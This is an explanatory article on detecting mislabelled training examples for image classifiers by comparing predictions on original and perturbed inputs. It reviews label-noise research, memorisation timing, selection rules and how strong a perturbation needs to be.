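# Filtering Training Labels by Prediction Consistency Under Input Perturbation

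## Wrong labels and what can be done with them

Filtering by prediction consistency is a way of finding wrong labels in a classifier's training data. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. It learns from examples that each pair an input with a label naming a class. This label is the example's *given label*, and it may be wrong. *Label noise* is the presence of wrong given labels, and the *noise rate* is the share of examples that have one. The filter compares a model's predictions on an original input and on altered copies of it to determine which given labels to treat as correct.

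### Where wrong labels come from

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used for over a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trace many of its faults to how it was built. An image's label usually reflects the search query that retrieved it, and the crowd workers who checked the images had little training. Some of the resulting errors are obvious, such as an image labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge. Others take an expert to spot, such as a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper", because most people could not tell the two species apart.

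Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, reviewed 60 papers and traced wrong labels to tired annotators, uneven expertise, data-entry mistakes and software that extracts diagnoses from written records. Medical experts also disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings, at rates between 5% and 40% in studies that measured this.

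Estimates of how common wrong labels are depend on who checks them and how thoroughly. In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets, then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%. This is a lower bound because the workers checked only the flagged labels. Volkov and colleagues instead re-annotated all 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set from scratch, and found about twice as many errors there. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared that relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

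| Test set | Wrong labels | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged examples |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged examples |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | Guo, from about 50 human votes per image |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged examples |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged examples |
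| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% | Northcutt and colleagues, sample of flagged examples |
| ImageNet | 5.83% | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged examples |
| ImageNet | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues, every image |
| ImageNet | 15.7% | Guo, from the earlier relabelling |

These are test sets, which people tend to curate with some care. Training sets gathered from the web can have a much higher share of wrong labels. An estimated 38% of the labels are wrong in Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures, and 20% in Food-101N, a set of food pictures.

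### Kinds of label noise

A noise rate measures how many labels are wrong, but for a filter it matters at least as much which ones are wrong. This is usually described with a transition matrix, a table whose entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i has the label j.

Under *symmetric* noise, every wrong class is equally likely. With K classes and noise rate ε, a label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and changes to each of the other classes with probability ε/(K − 1). For example, an annotator who labels a fifth of a set of handwritten digits at random is as likely to turn a 3 into a 0 as into an 8.

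In *class-dependent* noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. The standard example is confusion between trucks and automobiles. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with three workers per image. The workers swapped those two classes about 25–30% of the time, far more often than other pairs.

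How the errors are distributed among the classes matters even when the noise rates are similar. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, give an example with five classes. If half the examples of a class are mislabeled and the errors are symmetric, each of the other four classes gets 12.5% of the labels, and the true class leads each by 37.5 percentage points. If 45% are mislabeled and all the errors go to one other class, the true class leads that class by only 10 points.

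*Instance-dependent* noise varies with the input, so that hard inputs are mislabelled more often. For example, CIFAR-100 contains pictures of a man holding a flatfish that are officially labelled "flatfish", but annotators tend to label them "man". They would be unlikely to give that label to a picture of the fish alone, although its true class is the same. Wei, Zhu and colleagues tested whether human errors depend on the input by sorting the images of each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters by appearance and comparing the errors across clusters. If the noise depended only on class, every cluster of deer would have the same pattern of mistakes. The patterns differed by far more than chance would explain (p about 10⁻³⁶).

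Finally, an input may belong to none of the classes, which is called *open-set* noise. Sanchez, Guis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Classification with Noisy Labels*, give the example of a chair labelled "chihuahua" in a dataset of dog breeds. In ImageNet's validation set, 3.8% of images show no object from any of the 1,000 classes, and by the image counts of Volkov and colleagues, these images account for nearly a third of the set's wrong labels.

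A third of ImageNet's validation images show objects from several classes, so a label can be correct and still leave out most of what the image shows. Guo counts such labels as correct, and most error rates are calculated the same way, but a model that names another object in the image is also correct.

### From input to probabilities

A neural network classifier computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

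p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a network scores a picture 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The probabilities are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts "cat", and its *confidence*, the probability of the most likely class, is 0.84.

Training needs a measure of how badly the probabilities fit the given label. The standard one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the given label. If the picture's given label is "cat", the loss is 0.17. If it is "dog", the loss is 2.17. Confidence is 0.84 in both cases, because it takes no account of the given label. (Some of the literature uses "confidence" for the probability of the given label, which here would be 0.11 in the second case. The two are easy to confuse, and a filter that mixes them up will do something quite different from what its designer meant.)

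### Patterns first, memorisation later

After enough training, a model trained on wrong labels is often no use for finding them, because large networks can fit even labels assigned at random, where there is no pattern to learn. *Memorisation* is fitting an example's given label without learning anything that extends to similar inputs.

Networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of CIFAR-10's labels at random and examined the network's predictions for the mislabelled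 images. Early in training the network predicted the true class for many of these images, but later it switched to the wrong label.

Networks learn the correct labels before memorising the wrong ones because of the way training adds up corrections. Each example pushes the network's parameters by an amount that grows with the gap between the predicted probabilities and the given label. At the start all the gaps are about the same size, so the most common label has the most influence. Suppose that, of 100 pictures of trucks, 70 are labelled "truck" and 30 have labels scattered over nine other classes. Seventy pushes go towards "truck" and three or four towards each alternative. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), the scattered pushes largely cancel out, while those from a shared pattern reinforce each other. The network therefore learns to call all 100 pictures trucks,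 including the 30. The gaps on the 70 then shrink towards zero, so the 30 supply most of the remaining push and the network begins to memorise their labels. Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even in a simple linear classifier separating two clusters of points.

The argument assumes that right labels outnumber any one kind of wrong label and that the wrong labels do not share a pattern. Human errors can violate the second assumption. If the 30 wrong labels are all "automobile" and belong to the trucks that look most like cars, they form a pattern that the network can learn early. Wei, Zhu and colleagues found that networks memorised human errors more easily than artificial ones generated with the same transition matrix. At a noise rate of 40%, ordinary training reached a test accuracy 9 points lower with human errors than with artificial ones. For the same reason, *An Information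 Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) warns that under instance-dependent noise a measure of memorisation may partly capture learnable patterns in the errors.

In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic from partly wrong answers fitted the wrong labels before the right ones. The suggested reason is that when every update uses the whole dataset, a wrong label can affect the update more than a right one. The tendency to learn general patterns before fitting wrong labels is thus well supported for image classifiers with scattered errors, but it doesn't hold for all training, and it is weakest on the kinds of examples that real annotators mislabel.

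### The small-loss rule

If a network learns correct labels first, examples with wrong labels will have higher loss for a while. The older rule for cleaning data is therefore to treat examples with low loss partway through training as correctly labelled. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes this small-loss hypothesis as a cornerstone of a vast number of methods for noisy labels.

The best-known example is co-teaching, by Han and colleagues. It trains two networks from different random starting points. In each small batch, each network selects the examples with the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. The networks exchange selections because a network that trains on its own selection reinforces its own mistakes, and two networks make somewhat different mistakes. Both networks start by keeping every example, and over the first ten passes through the data they reduce the share they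 keep to one minus the noise rate, to discard the wrong labels before memorising them. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong at random, co-teaching raised test accuracy from 49% to 74%. Han and colleagues assumed that the noise rate was known, but in practice it seldom is.

The rule also depends on timing, since memorisation lowers the loss on wrong labels too. One remedy is to score labels over the whole of training instead of at a single moment. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many ways of scoring labels. The most reliable results came from averaging each example's probabilities over all training passes, then comparing the average for the given label with that of the most probable other label.

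A harder problem is that a high loss can reflect a difficult example as well as a wrong label. Liu and colleagues point out that low-loss selection favours easy examples, from which the network has little left to learn. High loss is also an unreliable sign of a wrong label. Guo examined the ImageNet validation images that all of 66 classifiers got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Selecting the same number of images by the lowest average probability of the given label, which is close to the small-loss rule, gave 58%. Both methods found wrong labels at a much higher rate than in the whole set, but about four in ten of the labels they flagged were correct. A single prediction on a single version of the input does not separate hard examples from mislabelled ones very well, which is one reason to test how the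 prediction behaves when the input changes.

### Keep, relabel or drop

Whatever test it uses, a filter can *keep* an example's given label, *relabel* the example, or *drop* it from training. The new label is usually a *pseudo-label*, meaning one that a model produced. Some methods discard only the label and keep using the input, which amounts to relabelling if they then train on the model's prediction. The chair among the dog breeds should only be dropped, because no breed label is correct for it.

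A filter that keeps or drops examples can mistakenly keep one with a wrong label or drop one with a correct label. Suppose 80 of 100 examples have correct labels, and a filter sorts them as follows.

| | Kept | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given label right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Given label wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

*Label precision* is the share of kept examples whose labels are right. Here it is 72 of 76, or 95%, up from 80% before filtering. *Clean retention* is the share of correctly labelled examples that the filter keeps, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Neither number means much alone, because a filter that keeps everything has a clean retention of 100% but leaves label precision at 80%. A filter that keeps only the ten easiest examples may well reach a label precision of 100%, but its clean retention is at most 12.5%, and the model has only those ten examples to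 learn from.

Even this pair of measures can make a filter look better than it is when the noise rate is low. The model that Northcutt and colleagues used flagged 275 labels in CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000 images, and crowd workers judged 221 of those labels correct. Dropping every flagged label would have left clean retention at about 98%, even though four out of five of the discarded labels were correct.

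## What a perturbed input reveals about a label

A *perturbation* is a change made to an input to test the model's prediction, such as mirroring, shifting, recolouring or blurring a photograph. Each version of the input, original or perturbed, is a *view*, and *prediction consistency* is agreement between the model's predictions on different views of the same input. A suitable perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. A mirrored photograph of a truck still shows a truck, so a network that recognises trucks should predict "truck" for both views. A network that has memorised a wrong label often predicts that label for the image it trained on but a different one when the image is perturbed.

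### Why a memorised label is fragile

In the earlier example of 100 truck pictures, 30 have scattered wrong labels, and one of those might be labelled "frog". Wheels and a cab cannot help the network fit this label, because the 70 pictures labelled "truck" have them too. The network must instead use details that only this picture has, perhaps the exact pattern of light on the windscreen. If a perturbation disturbs those details but leaves the wheels and the cab intact, the prediction tends to change to "truck". When the given label is right, the general features support it, so the prediction usually stays the same.

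*Fit without fear* (2021), on the mathematics of models that fit their training data exactly, compares such a model to raisin bread. The model agrees with the best possible classifier everywhere except in the raisins, which are pockets around mislabelled training examples. Perturbing a mislabelled example can move it out of its pocket.

The same can happen without a neural network. A random forest classifies by majority vote of many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) describes how single trees fit wrong labels inside thin strips, and how voting shrinks those strips until the wrong labels barely affect nearby predictions.

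Mislabelled examples can also cause correctly labelled ones to fail the consistency test. In a large enough dataset, almost any input lies close to some mislabelled example, so a small perturbation exists that changes the prediction. A deliberate search will find that perturbation, but a random perturbation is unlikely to hit it. This is a reason to test labels with random or fixed changes rather than changes optimised to fool the model.

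The pockets are not always small. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, trained convolutional networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, for 4,000 passes through the data. They gradually erased fine detail from each training image and measured how well the network's predictions still matched the given label. The smallest networks fitted mostly correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. Networks with just enough capacity to fit every label had small pockets, as the raisin picture implies, and their loss rose steeply as the image changed. Much larger networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a wide neighbourhood of the image. Prolonged training had a similar effect.

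The result means that a perturbation has to be strong enough to move the input out of the pocket, and that a bigger or longer-trained network may need a stronger one. It does not invalidate the test, because these perturbations were deliberately weak.

### Networks that had memorised nearly every label

Shon, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Vicinal Risk Minimization*, tested whether strong perturbations recover an image's true class. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with symmetric label noise until the networks reproduced nearly every given label, right or wrong. They then transformed the same training images with AutoAugment, which changes geometry and colour, and random erasing, which blanks out part of the image. For each image, they averaged the network's predictions over the transformed views and compared the average with the true label.

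| Nominal noise rate | Views | Accuracy on correctly labelled images | Accuracy on mislabelled images | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Original | 99.99% | 0.01% | 81.93% |
| 20% | Transformed | 96.01% | 54.72% | 88.55% |
| 50% | Original | 99.97% | 0.07% | 55.11% |
| 50% | Transformed | 93.09% | 40.58% | 69.51% |
| 80% | Original | 99.83% | 0.06% | 28.10% |
| 80% | Transformed | 77.29% | 14.82% | 32.38% |

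The noise rates are nominal because a label drawn at random is sometimes the true one. At a nominal rate of 20%, about 18% of the labels are wrong.

On the original images, the networks almost never predicted the true class of a mislabelled example, as one would expect after complete memorisation. But at 20% noise, when the images were transformed, the networks predicted the true class for more than half of the mislabelled examples and misclassified only 4% of the correctly labelled ones. The networks had learned what trucks look like and retained that knowledge even though they had also memorised the wrong labels.

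The other 45% of mislabelled images either kept the wrong label or moved to a third class. A filter that flags any departure from the given label would also catch those that moved to a third class, so it would flag at least 54.72% of the mislabelled images.

The signal weakens quickly as the noise rate rises. At nominal 80%, the prediction returned to the true class for only 15% of mislabelled images, and it left the true class for 23% of correctly labelled ones. A likely reason is that the prediction can only fall back on what the network learned from the other images. At nominal 20%, a truck has the label "truck" with probability 0.82 and each of the nine wrong labels with probability 0.02. At 80%, these probabilities are 0.28 and 0.08. "Truck" is still the most common label for trucks, but by a much smaller margin, and most of the training images around a truck have wrong labels. A perturbed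 view that leaves the region fitted to one wrong label may therefore land in a region fitted to another. Predictions for correctly labelled images become less stable for the same reason, since few nearby images support the right label.

Averaging over transformed views also made confidence more informative. A network that has memorised its training set is nearly certain about every image in it, including the mislabelled ones. In one of the experiments, the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.34 on the original images to 0.13 with the perturbed views. (Shon and colleagues also give a separation score of 0.9935 out of 1 at 50% noise. It compares the losses with and without the transformation, not mislabelled images with correct ones, so it is not a measure of how well a filter would do.)

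The perturbation must also be new to the network. Shon and colleagues trained a network on randomly cropped images, then tested it on random crops and on AutoAugment views. For mislabelled images, the network still predicted the wrong label on the crops, but its predictions shifted towards the true class on the AutoAugment views. It had seen random crops of these images with the wrong label during training, so it had memorised that label for the crops too.

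### How consistency falls during training

Memorisation takes time, so its effect on consistency should grow as training goes on. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*, tracked this on CIFAR-100. They defined consistency as the share of images for which the network predicts the same class before and after a random augmentation:

consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[class predicted for xᵢ = class predicted for x̃ᵢ]

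Here N is the number of images, x̃ᵢ is an augmented version of image xᵢ, and 1[…] is 1 if the two classes match and 0 otherwise. If 900 of 1,000 images keep their predicted class, consistency is 0.9. The formula does not use the given labels, so anyone can compute consistency without knowing which labels are wrong.

Networks trained on noisy labels were less consistent than networks trained on clean ones. As the noisy-label networks overfitted, their consistency on the training images fell along with their accuracy on held-out images. Englesson and Azizpour found that consistency fell much further on training images with wrong labels than on those with right ones. In a companion paper, *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), they found the same pattern when they compared two augmented views with each other instead of an augmented view with the original.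 The drop therefore does not depend on including the original image.

Englesson and Azizpour used the same kind of augmentations that the networks had trained on, which seems to conflict with the result for random crops. The difference may be in how many versions of each image there are to memorise. Shifting a small image by up to four pixels in each direction gives only 81 possible crops, and training can cover most of them in a few hundred passes. Englesson and Azizpour combined crops with mirroring, erased patches and random changes of colour and geometry, so 400 passes cover only a tiny fraction of the possible versions, at most 400 per image.

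A fall in consistency that accompanies memorisation could still be a mere by-product. To test this, Englesson and Azizpour added a term to the training loss that penalises disagreement between two views of an image. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, they then applied the term to some examples and not others:

| Examples with the consistency term | Best validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.5% |
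| Correctly labelled only | 72.9% |
| Mislabelled only | 74.1% |
| All | 74.7% |

Most of the benefit came from the mislabelled examples. This is expected if memorising a wrong label normally means treating one image differently from its close variants, because penalising that difference makes the label harder to memorise.

The penalty delays memorisation but does not rule it out. When Shon and colleagues trained networks with the same loss for up to 1,000 passes through the data, test accuracy peaked early and then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels. A network can keep the penalty low by predicting the same wrong label for every view. Anyone who trains with a consistency penalty should therefore test labels with different perturbations from those in the penalty.

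### Selecting examples with a mirror image

Yi and Huang (2021), in *Transform consistency for learning with noisy labels*, turned the observation into a selection rule. They compared each image with its mirror image, and measured the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities instead of checking only whether the top class matched. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over both directions. If the network gives class k probability p_k on the original and q_k on the mirror image, it equals

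D = Σ_k (p_k − q_k) log(p_k / q_k).

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.90 on the original image. If it gives 0.80 on the mirror image, D is 0.08. If it gives 0.20, D is 2.51. D also increases when the probabilities change but the predicted class doesn't. For example, if the probability of "truck" drops from 0.99 to 0.60, D is 1.63.

On CIFAR-10, with 50% symmetric noise and with 40% class-dependent noise, Yi and Huang found much smaller divergences for correctly labelled images than for mislabelled ones. They built the divergence into the loss that they used both to train the network and to choose its training examples:

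total loss = (1 − λ) × (classification loss on both views) + λ × D

The classification loss measures how far the predictions are from the given label and from the predictions of a slowly updated average of the network's past versions. The weight λ ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, depending on the dataset and the noise. In each batch, the network trained only on the examples with the smallest total loss. As in co-teaching, the share of examples kept fell to one minus the noise rate, which Yi and Huang assumed to be known. With 50% noise on CIFAR-10, the share fell to 75% after ten passes and 50% after twenty.

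Their method therefore extends the small-loss rule, with consistency as one ingredient. The table compares its test accuracy with that of co-teaching and with a version that lacks the divergence term. (Co-teaching does better here at 50% noise than the 74% that Han and colleagues reported.)

| Dataset and noise | Co-teaching | Yi and Huang, no divergence term | Yi and Huang, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
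| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 86.2% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 83.2% | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent 40% | 79.2% | 80.3% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 52.6% | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 45.6% | 48.9% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 22.1% | 26.0% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent 40% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 43.6% |

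The divergence term helped in every case, by 6 to 9 points on CIFAR-100 and by less on CIFAR-10. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10 it added only 0.4 points, so nearly all of the 11-point lead over co-teaching came from the rest of the method.

The comparison cannot show how well the divergence finds wrong labels, because the divergence term both ranks the examples and trains the network to be consistent. Englesson and Azizpour found this consistency training useful even without selection. The gain on real-world label noise was also much smaller. On Clothing1M, Yi and Huang reached 70.77%, against 67.44% for ordinary training and 70.67% for the best of the other selection methods they compared.

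### An apparent conflict

Yi and Huang treat inconsistent predictions as a sign of a wrong label. In *Jo-SRC*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2021) instead use disagreement between two views to pick out open-set images, those that belong to none of the classes, reasoning that mislabelled images of known classes "usually lead to consistent model predictions". Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) kept this assumption in a successor method, described in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*. If a truck labelled "frog" gets the same prediction on both views, Yi and Huang's divergence term counts in favour of the label, while Jo-SRC, once it has flagged the label as suspect, classes the image as belonging to another known class.

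One possible explanation is that these papers describe networks at different stages of training. Before a network memorises the label of a truck image labelled "frog", it predicts "truck" for every view of the image. After memorisation, it predicts "frog" for the original but often "truck" for a perturbed view. This is an inference, since none of these papers makes the comparison, but other results are relevant to it.

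The most direct evidence comes from Shon and colleagues, who followed four mislabelled CIFAR-10 images through training with 40% noise. Early on, the network predicted the true class for both the random crops and the AutoAugment views. Later, it settled on the wrong label for the crops but still predicted the true class for many of the AutoAugment views. Its predictions for the same images became inconsistent, as the explanation requires. Four images are a small sample, but Englesson and Azizpour also measured a fall in consistency across all of CIFAR-100.

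*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) found a similar pattern with correct labels. The network had learned to tell landbirds from waterbirds largely by the background, and had to memorise the few birds shown against the opposite background. After training had converged, blurring the images changed the prediction for about 70% of these birds, against 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Preliminary results suggest that the difference is smaller earlier in training. This was a single run on one dataset, but it supports the view that inconsistency late in training is a sign of memorisation, and it means that a memorised label can be correct.

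Jo-SRC's results fit the explanation, though they do not settle it. Yao and colleagues tested it on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes supplied open-set images and some of the remaining images had wrong labels. At nominal 20% symmetric noise, 44% of the mislabelled images belonged to known classes. At the best point in training, 61% of the images that Jo-SRC judged to be mislabelled members of known classes really were. By the end, only 43% were, no better than picking mislabelled images at random. At 80% noise, the figure fell from 96% to 73%, compared with 76% for random picking.

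Memorisation could cause this decline, but so could Jo-SRC's requirement that predictions fit labels more closely as training proceeds. This stricter requirement may flag more correctly labelled images, which would tend to pass the consistency check and dilute the group. The decline also did not appear under class-dependent noise, where the figure stayed at about 46%.

The explanation fits Yi and Huang's method less well. The method uses the divergence from the first passes, before much memorisation, and its network also trains on the mirror images, so they are not new views. Part of the conflict may come from the different measures. Jo-SRC checks only whether the top class changes, while the KL divergence can be large even when the top class stays the same. A network midway between "truck" and "frog" could predict the same class on both views with quite different probabilities, which Jo-SRC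 would count as consistent despite a large KL divergence.

The stage of training explains well why the same mislabelled image can be consistent at one time and inconsistent at another, but it is probably only part of the reason the two methods treat consistency in opposite ways.

### When to run the test

The comparison means different things before and after memorisation. In the simplest case, with a suitable perturbation, the predictions are as follows.

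| Given label | Before memorisation: original, then perturbed | After memorisation: original, then perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True class, true class | True class, true class |
| Wrong | True class, true class | Given label, often the true class |

Before memorisation, the model's predictions agree across views for both correctly and incorrectly labelled examples, so agreement alone cannot separate them. Wrong labels are better identified by comparing the prediction with the given label, and consistency adds only some assurance that the prediction is stable. After memorisation, the prediction on the original image matches the given label whether or not that label is right, so the useful test is whether the prediction on the perturbed view differs from the given label.

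Comparing the *perturbed* view's prediction with the given label works in both columns. If it is unclear how far memorisation has gone, this is safer than comparing the views only with each other.

An early test has to come after the network has learned the classes and before it has memorised the errors. The timing depends on the network, the learning rate and the augmentation. In *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021), a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise had memorised almost all the wrong labels by the fiftieth pass. If a network reproduces 99% of the given labels when perhaps 20% are wrong, the early period is over. Falling consistency on the training set is another warning sign, and it requires no estimate of the noise rate. Alternatively, one can use a network too small to memorise the errors, like the smallest ones that Gamba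 and colleagues trained, although it may also fail on difficult images with correct labels.

The main attraction of Kumar's procedure is that it tests labels after training has finished, which avoids the search for the right moment. It needs only the trained network and two predictions per image, but the perturbation must be new to the network and strong enough to move the image out of the pocket around a memorised label. Training for much longer than necessary can widen that pocket. A late test also depends on a moderate noise rate, since at a nominal 80% the perturbed views in Shon and colleagues' experiment rarely recovered the true class.

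Consistency is hardest to interpret between these periods. Networks memorise some wrong labels sooner than others, so at any one moment the network still consistently predicts the true class for some mislabelled images, while its prediction for others already changes from the given label to the true class under perturbation. A single cut-off on the agreement between views would treat these two groups in opposite ways, although both are mislabelled.

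## Choosing the perturbation and its strength

The perturbation must change the input enough to move it away from the memorised point, or wrong labels will pass the test. But if it changes the input so much that the true class is no longer recognisable, the test will reject correct labels.

Suppose a network has memorised its training labels, and two of its training images show similar handwritten 3s, one labelled "3" and the other "7". The table gives invented but plausible predictions as blur increases on images 28 pixels wide.

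| Blur radius | What is left of the digit | Prediction for the 3 labelled "3" | Prediction for the 3 labelled "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 3 | 7 |
| 0.3 pixels | Nearly everything, including the memorised details | 3 | 7 |
| 1 pixel | The strokes, with soft edges | 3 | 3 |
| 3 pixels | A rounded shape with the gaps on the left closed | 8 | 8 |
| 8 pixels | A grey patch | Unrelated to the digit | Unrelated to the digit |

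Only the one-pixel blur separates the two labels. The wrong label passes at 0.3 pixels, and both labels fail at 3 pixels, where a filter that relabelled the second image would replace one wrong label with another. A stronger perturbation is not simply a stricter test, because the wrong label "8" would have passed at 3 pixels if it had been the second image's given label.

### Expansion and separation

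Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) expressed similar requirements as mathematical conditions in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They studied self-training, in which a new classifier learns from the pseudo-labels of an older one. Wrong pseudo-labels play the same role in their theory as wrong given labels do here.

Let 𝒯 be a set of allowed transformations and r a small distance. The transformation set of an input x contains everything within r of a transformed version of x:

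B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − T(x)‖ ≤ r for some T in 𝒯}.

The *neighbourhood* of x contains the inputs whose transformation sets overlap with that of x:

N(x) = {x′ : B(x) ∩ B(x′) ≠ ∅}.

Two pictures of trucks are neighbours if perturbing each can produce the same image. The neighbourhood N(V) of a group V consists of all the neighbours of its members.

*Expansion* means that small groups have large neighbourhoods. Write P_i(V) for the share of class i that belongs to V. The data satisfy (a, c)-expansion if, for every class i and every group V with P_i(V) ≤ a,

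P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1}.

*Separation* means that perturbations rarely change the true class. For all but a share μ of inputs, everything in B(x) must belong to the same class as x.

Suppose that 10% of trucks have wrong labels and c is 6. The neighbourhood of these trucks covers at least 60% of all trucks, so at least 50% of all trucks are correctly labelled neighbours of mislabelled ones. A classifier that gives the same prediction throughout each transformation set must also give neighbours the same prediction. If it predicted the wrong labels for the 10%, it would also predict them for the 50%, so it fits the training labels better by predicting the correct class for both groups.

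The theorem makes this precise. Let ā be the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. The theorem requires ā < 1/3 and (ā, c̄)-expansion with c̄ > 3, and it sets c = min{1/ā, c̄}. The new classifier Ĝ must minimise a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels, with weight (c + 1)/(c − 1), and its inconsistency under perturbation, with weight 2c/(c − 1). Its error then satisfies

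Err(Ĝ) ≤ (2/(c − 1)) · Err(G_pl) + (2c/(c − 1)) · μ,

where Err(G_pl) is the error rate of the pseudo-labels. Here are some invented values for a dataset with 10% wrong labels in every class:

| Perturbation | c | μ | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.2 | 0.1% | 9.4% |
| Moderate | 6 | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Strong | 9 | 3% | 9.3% |

Expansion fails when the perturbation is too weak. A 0.3-pixel blur, for example, leaves most 3s too far apart to be neighbours, so the correctly labelled ones have no influence on the others. A perturbation that is too strong makes separation fail, as when a 3-pixel blur turns some 3s and 8s into the same image. Expansion can grow quickly with the perturbation radius. In an example from Wei, Shen and colleagues, each class is a round cloud of normally distributed points. A certain small radius gives (0.5, 1.5)-expansion, which is too little for the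 theorem, but tripling the radius gives (0.16, 6)-expansion, which is enough.

The theorem does not specify how much to blur a photograph. Its conditions concern all possible inputs, and training examples are usually too far apart to be neighbours, so one cannot measure c from them. The theorem also covers only a classifier trained to be consistent, while a filter may test a network trained without that requirement.

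### Measuring strength by its effect

Pixel distance is a poor substitute for c. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild perturbations to test images and recorded how much each one changed the pixels and how often it changed the prediction.

| Perturbation | Distance moved, CIFAR-10 | Predictions changed, CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | OCTMNIST |
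|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Brightness +10% | 19.1 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Faint random noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 1.8% | 21.9% |
| Contrast +10% | 7.6 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 2.2% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, brightening changed pixel values twice as much as JPEG compression did but changed about an eighth as many predictions. Noise changed pixel values by the same amount in every dataset, but it changed twelve times as many predictions on the retinal scans as on STL-10. The two-degree rotation left the small scans unchanged, so a filter relying on it would have kept every label the network had memorised.

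Kalita and Singh also raised the strength of all six perturbations through five levels and used AUROC to measure how well consistency separated correct predictions from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. It fell from 0.903 at the mildest level to 0.755 at the strongest, compared with 0.920 for plain confidence. The networks had not trained on these images, so the experiment shows the harm from strong perturbations but not their benefit in exposing memorised labels.

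For the same reason, Kalita and Singh's mostly negative conclusion about consistency applies only partly to label filtering. They proved that a perturbation can change the predicted class only if the top score's lead over the runner-up is at most √2 times the size of the change it causes in the scores. Among images with equal leads, the size of that change predicted errors hardly better than chance (0.515). Inconsistency on a clean, unfamiliar image therefore mostly means that the network was already unsure. Consistency added information when something had distorted the network's confidence. On images corrupted with noise, a score based on blur alone reached 0.878, against 0.753 for the lead, probably because blur removes some of the noise. Memorisation also distorts confidence, so a test of memorised labels probably resembles the noisy-image case, but Kalita and Singh did not run one.

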